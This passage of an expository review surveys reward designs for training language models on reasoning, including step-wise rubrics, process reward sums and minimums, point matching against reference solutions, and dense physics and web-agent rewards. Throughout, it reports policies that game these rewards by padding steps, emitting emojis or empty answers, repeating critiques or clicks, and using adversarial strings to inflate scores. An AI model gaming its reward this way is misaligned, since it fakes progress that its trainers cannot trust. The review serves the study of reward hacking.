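The budget for pitfalls is negative, and a pitfall applies when the solution makes the mistake. Adding up the values for step $k$ of answer $i$ gives $d_{k,i}$. The method then compares this total with the totals for the same step number in the other answers to the problem, whose mean is $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. Every token in the step receives the advantage

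$$\hat A_{i,k}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed from a reward $r_i$ that combines a score for a correct final answer with one for following the format. The second term is zero if a step's reward is the same in every answer, and its absolute value can't exceed about 2.65 in a group of eight answers.

Suppose the sum that comes to 2318 takes three steps. The first finds 1683, the second finds 950, and the third subtracts the overlap, 315. The rubric lists all three as suggested steps and adding the overlap as a pitfall. The policy writes four solutions. One is complete and correct, one adds 315 by mistake, and two get the first step wrong but do the rest properly.

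| Answer | Outcome term | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +1.73 | +2.73 | +1.73 | +2.31 |
| Honest slip | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 | −2.31 |
| Each solution with a wrong first step | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 | 0.00 |

Training now reinforces the slip's correct first step and strongly discourages its wrong third step. But it still penalizes the correct second step in all three failed solutions, because every answer got that step right, so its rubric term is zero. The method therefore corrects unfair penalties only for steps that some other answers got wrong.

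The comparison also assumes that steps with the same number correspond, although the second step in one answer may match the third in another. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 items and agreed with 89.3% of its marks and 80.7% of its step numbers.

The formula guarantees less than Xie and colleagues claim. They argue that no answer can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the two terms are separate. But an undeserved mark still raises the advantage of the step that receives it, and when every answer in a group is wrong, all the signal except the format mark comes from the rubric. The method does limit how far the reward spreads, because credit for an item reaches only the tokens of one step and no longer reinforces ten rewrites of it.

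### Which parts of the method matter

The table shows Qwen3-8B's average final-answer accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO, used here with a reward for the final answer and no rubric.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.40 |
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.26 |
| Whole-answer rubric reward | 68.96 |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 72.53 |
| Step-wise, with the two terms merged | 72.06 |
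| Step-wise, pitfalls only | 71.97 |
| Step-wise, without normalization across answers | 56.76 |

The step-wise reward also did better with the 32-billion-parameter model, at 75.81 against 73.06 for the whole-answer reward.

Merging the outcome and the rubric into one score that was still assigned to particular steps lowered the result by only 0.47 points. Changing the judge had a larger effect. The result was 70.86 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 71.00 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Separating the two terms was meant to remove the incentive to loop, but the loop test didn't include the merged version.

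Without normalization across answers, training collapsed. Items that every answer met still earned points, and the policy learned to put its entire solution under a single "Step 1" heading, which then received all the credit. One answer to a problem about remainders had a single step of more than 4,000 tokens, including repeated checks and restatements.

The pitfalls-only version, which penalizes errors but gives no points for matching reference steps, came within 0.56 points of the full method. Applying the same penalties to whole answers gave an accuracy of 67.69. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from penalizing errors where they occur, and a model can't gain points from such a reward by padding its answer to match more reference steps.

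The evidence that the steps themselves improved is weaker, because it comes from one answer to each of 30 AIME problems. All 14 of the step-wise policy's correct answers had only correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 for the whole-answer policy. If the two answers with wrong steps were distributed at random among these 26, both would be in the whole-answer group about one time in five. The untrained model's four correct answers in this sample also had no wrong steps, although half its correct answers in the larger sample had at least one.

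### Why a sum rewards repetition

Before rubrics became common, researchers rewarded steps with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, usually for correctness. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined the sum of these scores with a reward for the correct answer. After one pass through the training data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.90% to 11.16%. When trained with only the reward for correct answers, the same model reached 30.58%.

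The policy had learned to write many tiny steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with headings like "Understand pattern" and then wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave one of these, "Step nothing", only 0.13, but the total for the answer reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 in the experiments, so 39 steps at 0.13 would earn more.

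If the steps of a solution score $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and the policy adds one more, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}r_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i+r_{n+1}\qquad\text{but}\qquad \min(r_1,\dots,r_{n+1})\le\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, every added step that scores above zero raises the reward, even if it only repeats an earlier step. Adding steps can't raise the minimum score, because the worst step is still there. This assumes that new text leaves the earlier scores unchanged, which is true of models that score each step using only the text up to that point. As with the sum, adding text can't lower the score under a rubric that only checks whether certain items are present, but the rubric gives credit for each item only once, whereas a sum over steps has no upper limit.

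In the example below, a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the last of them wrong.

| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three steps | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| The same, with the first step repeated five more times | 6.50 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| One harmless sentence that scores 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to keep the total bounded. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. Their Delta method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. The differences cancel in the sum, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. With both methods, accuracy was 31.44%, slightly better than with the reward for correct answers alone. Neither method distinguishes a useful step from one that is merely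 true, which later researchers tried to do by rewarding progress along a reference solution.

### Averages and step counts

Correct filler raises an average by diluting the errors, even though the average has an upper limit. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 40% of the reward on the share of steps that a judge marked correct and 60% on the judge's overall verdict. The policy began to split simple arithmetic into several steps, and a problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39. With one wrong step, that increase would raise the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four the paper compared.

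Another of their rewards divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The policy then put its whole solution into a single step, which earned full credit if the judge accepted it.

A third, called selective advantage, addresses the same problem as the step-wise rubric. It removes the penalty from correct steps in failed solutions and the reward from wrong steps in successful ones, so the correct 950 in the honest slip would get 0 instead of −0.58. It was the most accurate of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the judge found few of the errors in them.

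Repetition can exploit a precision score in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learns to write critiques, rather than solutions as in *ScalePRM*. When the model was rewarded for recall of the points in human critiques, it wrote far too many critiques. An F-score, which also counts precision, worked until late in training, when the model began to repeat identical critiques. If each copy counts as a match, one good critique and one bad one have a precision of 50%, but writing the good one four times raises it to 80%. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

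### Why a minimum rewards saying nothing

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the worst step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

The worst step and all the steps before it get the lowest score, and later steps get nothing. When the step scores were summed instead, training collapsed at training step 25 because the policy learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, and never solve the problem. When trained with the minimum score, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a reward based only on final answers.

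But at training step 270, the policy began to exploit the minimum too, by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, and it did not mark these outputs as errors.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same collapse when they used the minimum step score from another process reward model as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It received a perfect reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model training on AIME problems, and it could solve almost none of them, so it had little chance to earn the reward through correct solutions.

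They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 for a small process reward model that used only the last step's score. For a second model, which used the minimum step score, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.44. This fits the inequality, since added text can't raise the lowest step score, but the second model was also larger, and a larger version of the first resisted the attack fairly well. Using the minimum therefore offers some protection against padding, but it doesn't stop a solution from scoring well by leaving out the mathematics.

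Checking the final answer removes the incentive to give an empty response. Cheng and colleagues added this check for a tenth of their training problems, which kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, though nearly all of the gain came from one of the five benchmarks.

Such a check doesn't prevent repetition. When they doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run with another model, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward for their correct answers barely helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

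## Rewarding progress along a reference solution

Unlike a sum of step scores, a reward for progress gives no credit for repeating earlier steps. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues build such a reward from one reference solution per problem. They also try to ensure that the steps never receive more reward than the answer.

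### Counting the points reached

A language model first divides the reference solution into reasoning points, which are results that later steps can use without deriving them again. The final answer, or goal, is one of these points. For the sum that comes to 2318, the points could be the subtotals 1683, 950 and 315, and the answer.

If the reference solution has $n$ points and $s$ is the set that an attempt has reached so far, progress is the count

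$$\phi(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(\text{point }i\in s)$$

The method cuts each attempt into segments, usually by dividing the token budget into four equal chunks. A judge reads the attempt up to the end of each segment, and the segment earns the increase in the count:

$$\hat r_t=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

A segment that derives 1683 again earns nothing, and neither does "Step nothing". Additional text still can't lower $\phi$, because $\phi$ is in effect a rubric of equally weighted items that each check whether something is present.

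This count is flawed because it can reward a failed attempt that follows the reference solution more than a correct solution that takes another route. An attempt that finds all three subtotals and then adds the overlap by mistake reaches three points and earns 3. One that correctly lists and adds all 46 numbers reaches only the answer, so it earns 1.

### Full credit for reaching the goal

Fu and colleagues fix this by having a model draw a graph of which points are prerequisites for which. A point then also counts as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Every point in the graph leads to the goal, so an attempt that reaches the goal gets credit for every point.

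| Attempt | Plain count | With the repair | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All 46 numbers listed and added | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Honest slip: adds 315, gets 2948 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| List without the 99, gets 2219 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bogus derivation of 2318 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The repair helps other routes only when they succeed. A near miss like 2219 still earns nothing.

With the repair, the best policies under this reward are the same as under binary grading, provided that some policy can always reach the goal. The proof is short. An attempt starts with no points, and the increases cancel when added up:

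$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big]=\phi(s_T)\le n$$

An attempt that reaches the goal gets $n$, and no other attempt can get $n$ because the goal is itself one of the points. A policy therefore averages $n$ only if it always reaches the goal, and policies that always reach the goal are exactly the ones that score highest under binary grading.

This result covers only perfect policies, while training compares imperfect ones. Suppose a policy can either work carefully, always reaching three of the four points but never finishing, or take a risky approach that finishes with probability $q$ and otherwise reaches none of the points. Binary grading favours the risky approach whenever $q$ is above zero. Point matching gives a reward of 3 for the careful approach and an average of $4q$ for the risky one, so it favours the careful approach until $q$ exceeds 3/4. A policy that always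 finished would beat both, but training has to find it first.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers rewarded increases in a measure of progress long before they trained language models this way. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 experiment that shows why decreases must count too. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap went towards the goal. A language model can exploit a sum of step scores in the same way, by repeating a harmless step.

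Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general remedy. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the ordinary reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. When $\gamma=1$, there is no discount, and a cyclist who completes a lap loses while riding away from the goal whatever they earned riding toward it. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policies are best, and that any other kind of addition might, unless one assumes more about the task. One of their potentials, which Klassen reproduces, was for an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order, and it depended on how many flags the agent had already collected, much like the count of points.

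The theorem has a condition on the potential of final states. Without discounting, the added rewards sum to $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, so their total depends on the final state's potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has an original reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has an original reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, adding the potential to the original reward gives totals of 110 and 1,000, so the ending with no original reward scores higher. Setting the potential of every ending to zero prevents this.

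For a reasoning problem, that rule would cancel the partial credit. The attempt with the honest slip would earn 3 for its subtotals and lose 3 when it stopped, leaving it with the same total as a blank page. If training used these totals, the model would again have no differences in score to learn from when every attempt in a group failed.

Fu and colleagues therefore let failed attempts keep their credit. Their reward matches potential-based shaping up to the final step, but the 1999 theorem no longer applies, so their proof assumes a policy that can always succeed. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a similar tradeoff. Its method also leaves potentials in place at the end of an episode to speed up learning, and relies on the rest of the procedure to recover the best policy.

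The classical guarantee also requires a potential that stays fixed over time, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out. A count based on a rubric that changes during training, like the one in *MetaRubric*, would not meet this requirement.

### Signal and noise

The main argument for accepting a weaker guarantee is that binary rewards become very noisy on long problems. Fu and colleagues compare rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average training update divided by the standard deviation of updates across attempts. The number of attempts needed for a reliable update grows with the inverse square of this ratio.

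Suppose the policy reaches each of $n$ points with probability $p$ once it has the prerequisites. Then it reaches the goal with probability $p^n$. For a rare event of probability $q$, the mean is about $q$ and the standard deviation about $\sqrt q$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt q$. The theorem gives these rates:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Binary | Proportional to $p^{n/2}$ |
| Points, one score for the whole attempt | Proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ |
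| Points, separate rewards for segments | At least of order $1/\log n$ |

The second and third rates hold only under certain assumptions about how the points depend on one another. With $p=0.8$, going from 8 points to 24 multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 36 under binary grading and by three under a whole-attempt count. With segment rewards, the ratio stays constant if each point depends on the one before, and improves with length if the points are independent.

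The advantage is smaller when many points depend on one difficult chain of steps, because the policy tends to reach either most of the points or very few. In the worst case, the ratio for segment rewards also falls to $n^{-1/2}$. Olympiad problems in which everything follows from one idea may be like this.

Fu and colleagues tested the theory on a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and a series of operations on a matrix. In both tasks, the result of each step is easy to check. The advantage over binary rewards grew with the number of steps, and it grew faster for the separate puzzles, as the theory predicts.

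A high ratio means only that the updates are consistent with one another. If a judge reliably gave points for padding, training would be very efficient at teaching the model to pad.

### Where the guarantee fails

In the mathematics experiments, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It was instructed to decide whether each point appears correctly in the attempt and to ignore whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A bogus derivation of 2318 therefore reaches the goal and earns all four points, instead of the one it earned under the plain count.

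A better judge could not eliminate these false positives without changing the reward. A policy that always guesses correctly is optimal under binary grading, so it must also be optimal under any reward with the same best policies. Point matching therefore cannot guarantee the same best policies as binary grading without allowing false positives.

The repair also makes a guess more valuable. A wrong final answer doesn't reduce the points already earned, so a policy loses nothing by guessing. Guessing helps most when the attempt has made the least progress. If a guess is right with probability $g$, it adds $g$ on average to an attempt that has already reached three of the four points, and $4g$ to an attempt that has reached none.

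The real graphs don't always meet the proof's requirement that every correct answer earn full marks, either. When a model draws the graph for a mathematics problem, its instructions prohibit letting the final answer stand in for specific derivations, constructions or case analyses. In the example that accompanies those instructions, a correct final answer earns nine of ten points, including those it covers indirectly. An attempt that reaches every point except the answer also earns nine, so a correct attempt can score the same as a failed one.

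In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues added the binary mark to every segment's reward, which breaks such ties. On their hardest mathematics problems, they used the point reward alone.

If the token budget is too short for any policy to finish, the assumption behind the proof is false, and the best policy is the one that collects the most points before the text is cut off.

### Longer problems

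GSM-Infinite generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of steps. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems of three lengths, with these success rates:

| Training reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Binary | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Probability of the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
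| Points, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, binary grading did slightly better than segment rewards, and the best reward was based on the probability the policy assigns to the reference solution after its own reasoning. Segment rewards did clearly better on problems with 16 and 24 steps, though the policy still failed four out of five of the longest ones. Rewarding progress also worked much better than rewarding correctness, which lets a true but useless segment earn reward.

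Without the binary mark, the score at 24 steps fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, below the 9.1% for the binary mark alone. Fu and colleagues found that the mark helps the policy learn to format its answer and finish within the budget. It may also help because it applies to every segment of a correct solution. In their analysis, each segment is otherwise reinforced only by its own increase, so a segment that prepares for later progress without reaching a point would get no credit.

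Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, reduced the score to 7.1%, perhaps because it magnifies small differences between failed attempts.

The results on competition mathematics were mixed. After point-matching training on problems with reference solutions by Gemini 3 Flash, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of AIME 2025 problems on a single try, compared with 56.0% after binary training and 51.0% before training. The difference between the two methods is less than one problem out of 30. On HMMT 2025, point matching scored 37.9% against 35.4% for binary training. Its lead was larger on the training problems (25.8% against 20.3%), so some of what the model learned may not have transferred.

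### Problems the model had never solved

Fu and colleagues tested the method on problems where binary grading gives almost no signal. They selected 382 problems that Qwen3-4B failed in all 16 attempts within 8K tokens (1K is 1,024) but sometimes solved when shown the first ten paragraphs of the reference solution. They trained an instruction-tuned version of the model with a budget of 4K or 8K tokens, then tested it on these problems with 16K.

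| Training | Budget | Solved in one try | Solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Binary | 4K | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Opening of the reference solution shown | 4K | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, only in the reference order | 4K | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points, without the repair | 4K | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points, with the repair | 4K | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Binary | 8K | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Points, without the repair | 8K | 4.1% | 11.7% |
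| Points, with the repair | 8K | 3.9% | 12.5% |

About 95% of attempts gave the point-matching policy a training signal, compared with about 0.2% under binary grading. Success rates were low, but these were problems on which binary training had made no progress. Requiring the points in the reference order removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the policy needed to be able to work through a problem in a different order from the reference.

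The repair helped with the 4K budget and made almost no difference with 8K. This is surprising because the model solved none of the problems at 4K before training, so full credit for the goal could hardly have mattered at first. The reward also gives credit for a prerequisite when the attempt reaches the points that depend on it, which may have helped attempts that skipped steps.

With the 8K budget, the policy's responses became shorter, and it tended to guess the answer and stop reasoning early. Fu and colleagues suspect that the pressure to finish within the budget caused this, since a policy that can't finish in 4K tokens can earn points only by reaching intermediate results. At test time, the 4K policy did better with eight tries and the 8K policy did slightly better with one, although they present the 4K policy as the better one.

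Early guessing is to be expected when the reward doesn't penalize guesses, though binary grading doesn't penalize them either. The test counted only final answers, so the share of successes that came from lucky guesses is unknown.

### Calibrating the judge

All of these results depend on a judge that recognizes real progress. Fu and colleagues propose a way to check the judge without human labels. They put the beginning of the reference solution into the policy's prompt, varying the amount from none of it to all of it, and let the policy continue. If the judge's count measures progress, it should rise with the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

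They used this test to choose the judge's prompt. The best prompt makes the judge quote its evidence word for word before it marks a point. The count from this prompt had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rate, compared with 0.768 for a standard rubric prompt. Without ties, these values mean that the count and the success rate put about 93% and 88% of pairs of cases in the same order.

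Fu and colleagues expect the success rate to grow linearly with the count, but that conflicts with the model in their theorem. If a policy has a 0.8 probability of reaching each of 24 points, it finishes only about 7% of the time after reaching the first 12. A rank correlation doesn't depend on linear growth, because it compares only the order.

A more serious limitation is that the test attempts begin with genuine progress copied from the reference solution. A judge could rank these attempts well and still give points to one that only lists plausible intermediate results, and training might produce attempts of that kind. The researchers also recommend checking the judge on a few hand-made attempts that go wrong at a known place, which could include attempts padded with plausible results.

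### Scoring against the whole reference solution

Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, use a reference solution without dividing it into points. A judge compares an attempt with the full reference and gives a score $\tilde s$ from 1 to 5, which the method rescales to

$$s=\frac{\tilde s-1}{4}$$

The policy never sees the reference. The judge, a copy of the untrained policy (Qwen3-4B-Instruct), estimates how likely a model that had produced the policy's reasoning would be to go on to the reference solution. This first stage of training uses problems that the model had failed in 64 attempts. A second stage trains the policy on binary rewards alone.

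A wrong guess can lower the score under this scale. Reasoning that leads to a different answer should get a 1, while reasoning that is on the right track but incomplete should get a 3. An attempt at the sum that finds the three subtotals and stops would therefore earn 0.5, but a strict judge would give it 0 if it went on to the wrong total of 2948. If a correct guess earns full marks, guessing raises the expected score under that judge only when it is right more than half the time. A lenient judge could still give the wrong total a 3, since that level also covers reasoning that is "mildly flawed".

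A second version scores the attempt after each heading. If $s_1,\dots,s_T$ are these scores, the segments receive the advantages

$$A_1=s_1-s_T,\qquad A_t=s_t-s_{t-1}\quad (t>1)$$

With this formula, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5, so training discourages the opening of a successful solution. If an attempt starts at 0.5 and falls to 0, training reinforces its opening. The advantages always add up to zero, regardless of the final score. Two alternative formulas produced similar accuracy, so the choice of formula seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

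The table gives single-try accuracy after both stages.

| First-stage training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 26.6% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| One score per attempt | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| Scores by segment | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

Giving the whole attempt a single score improved on binary training by 3.7 points on average, and scoring each segment improved on it by 3.1. After the first stage alone, binary training was still ahead on IMO-AnswerBench. Segment scores had no clear advantage over a single score here, though they did on the longest GSM-Infinite problems.

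Using partial credit only in the first stage also limits how far the policy can exploit it. A habit that raises the judge's score without helping to solve problems is no longer rewarded in the second stage, although a correct answer reached by luck still is. In a first-stage test on several subjects, a 4-billion-parameter judge also improved an 8-billion-parameter policy. Binary rewards did better than partial credit in that test's coding problems, where programs can be run against tests.

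### Judge errors and side effects

Xiang and colleagues tested how much the reference solution helps the judge. They averaged two error rates: the share of wrong answers that the judge scored above 3 and the share of right answers that it scored below 4. A judge that scored at random would average 50%.

| Judge, on mathematics | Correct reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
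| 0.6 billion parameters | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 billion | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| 14 billion | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

For judges with at least 4 billion parameters, having the right reference mattered far more than the judge's size. But this test measures only whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and partial credit also depends on whether it can tell a failed attempt that deserves a 2 from one that deserves a 3. To check this, the researchers compared the scores of unfinished attempts with the success rate of 32 continuations, and found a noisier but broadly similar trend.

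They report side effects on length and format. An attempt longer than 16,384 tokens earned zero, because otherwise the policy could raise its reward by writing too much. With segment scores, answers still grew until they reached the limit, then shortened sharply. The headings that marked the segments also mostly disappeared. Before training, about 98% of answers had at least one heading and most had several, but afterwards many had one or none. If an answer has only one segment, $A_1=s_1-s_T=0$, so the judge's score has no effect on it.

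Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss of headings to the length limit, because answers kept their headings in a run without the limit. But that run also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect. Mahmoud and colleagues had a stronger judge re-mark answers throughout training. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues did this, so we don't know how much undeserved credit either method gave.

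### Correcting the first wrong step

A reference solution can also help correct failed attempts without a partial-credit score. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the policy compares its failed attempt with the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. For the honest slip, it would change "add 315" to "subtract 315".

The replacement steps were tested on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuations from the model's original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% from a replacement written with the reference solution. Replacements written without the reference raised the rate only to 0.17%.

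The policy then learns to imitate the text up to the error followed by the corrected step, before ordinary training on binary rewards. Padding has no benefit in the imitation stage because there is no score to raise. The main risk is that the policy could memorize the final answer from a corrected step, so the researchers discarded corrected steps that contained it.

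## Binary and partial credit trained side by side

The cleanest test of partial credit is to train the same model twice on the same problems and change only the reward for wrong answers. Several groups have run similar tests, usually calling binary rewards sparse and rewards that also distinguish between wrong answers dense. Their results conflict, partly because "dense" covers different kinds of credit. Some dense rewards compare an attempt with a reference solution, while others give points for the form of an answer. Most of the experiments measured only accuracy, which can fall without any reward hacking or rise alongside it.

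### Points for the form of a physics answer

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,268 physics problems with a relative of GRPO that also normalizes rewards within each group of answers. The binary reward gives 1 if the final answer is the right option, a number within 1% of the right one, or an equivalent formula. The dense reward adds four more terms, whose sum is $b$ below, and limits the total to between −1 and 1:

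$$r_{\text{binary}}=r_{\text{ans}}\qquad r_{\text{dense}}=\max\big(-1,\ \min(1,\ r_{\text{ans}}+b)\big)$$

| Term | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{ans}}$ | 1 | The final answer matches |
| $r_{\text{fmt}}$ | 0.10 | The response puts an answer in the required box |
| $r_{\text{dim}}$ | 0.15 | It contains units, and the program recognizes all of them |
| $r_{\text{sym}}$ | 0.20 | It contains a typeset fraction that the program can parse |
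| $r_{\text{cons}}$ | −0.25 | The answer violates a recorded energy or momentum balance by more than 5% |

None of the four extra terms compares the working with a reference solution. Yang intended the units term to check dimensional consistency, but the program only checks that each unit exists, so a force in metres passes. A wrong answer can therefore earn 0.45 without any correct physics.

One of Yang's examples has eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct and four are wrong.

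| Attempt | Binary reward | Dense reward | Binary advantage | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct answer | 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction but no units | 0 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units but no fraction | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

(Yang prints slightly different dense advantages, which don't follow from these rewards.) The answer of 19.8 is just outside the 1% tolerance, but training discourages it more than either answer of 42.0. If the four wrong attempts made up the whole group, the best-formatted 42.0 would get an advantage of +1.23 and 19.8 would get 0.

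Yang's explanation is that normalization removes any shift or rescaling of a group's rewards, so extra reward terms matter only where they change the order of the answers. The dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers. Training then favours wrong answers that look right over those that don't.

The inference isn't quite correct, because normalization preserves uneven spacing as well as order. In the example, the advantage of a correct answer falls from 1.00 to 0.96 although every correct answer still ranks first. Yang covers this effect in a separate argument. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and the extra terms add up to $\Delta$, the average advantage of a correct answer is roughly

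$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\Delta^2/12}}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With $\Delta=0.45$, the advantage shrinks by only about 3% when half the answers are correct and by about 8% when one in ten is correct. Any serious harm would therefore have to come from the ranking of wrong answers.

But ranking wrong answers is the purpose of partial credit. Yang's argument is convincing against points for units and fractions, but it doesn't apply to points for steps that lead towards the answer. The experiment also left out the problems where partial credit can help most, because Yang removed the roughly 22% of training problems that the untrained model either always or never solved.

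After 60 training steps with the same random seed, the two policies had these scores:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Binary | Dense | Binary, all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 32.2, 43.1, 43.4 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 45.4, 45.3, 48.0 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 25.6, 25.0, 28.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open questions | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 37.0, 36.1, 30.4 |

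On multiple-choice questions, the dense reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points.

The largest gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is weak evidence. Yang trained the dense version with only one seed, and the binary scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds. The seed used for the comparison gave the lowest of the three binary scores, so other seeds could have made the gap larger. The choice of judge also matters, since replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an open model cut the binary policy's improvement over the untrained model on PhysReason from 8.3 points to 2.8. The results on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A are more convincing because all three binary runs beat the dense one by more than the binary scores differ from one another.

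Yang concludes that the policy learned to collect points for form. The reorderings show that the reward encouraged this, but they don't show how often the policy did it. The dense policy also gained 11.2 points on PhysOlym-A, so it learned a good deal of real physics or at least how to finish its answers. (Failing to commit to a final answer was one of the untrained model's common faults.)

### The commonest click

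In *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the partial credit did come from a reference. The researchers trained models to operate workplace software through a browser, on tasks such as sorting a list or ordering equipment. A script supplied a correct sequence of actions for each task, which the researchers split into single decisions. For each decision, the model received the current page and its earlier actions, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the next action.

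They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Credit for the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for only the right type of action | Stable training and the best performance |
| Fully dense | Text similarity to the reference action | Average reward quickly reached about 0.6, then swung widely |
| Piecewise dense | Exact match for the type, text similarity for the details | The policy wrote endless actions after the marker that ends its answer |

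Under the fully dense reward, the policy learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, such as `click('a324')`, where `a324` identifies a button. Its responses shrank to almost nothing because it no longer needed to reason about the page.

It is easy to see why this worked. Suppose the correct action is `click('a1029')`, which adds a sort order in one of the paper's examples. A common measure of similarity counts the single-character edits $D$ needed to turn one text into the other, and divides by the length $n$ of the longer text:

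$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{D}{n}$$

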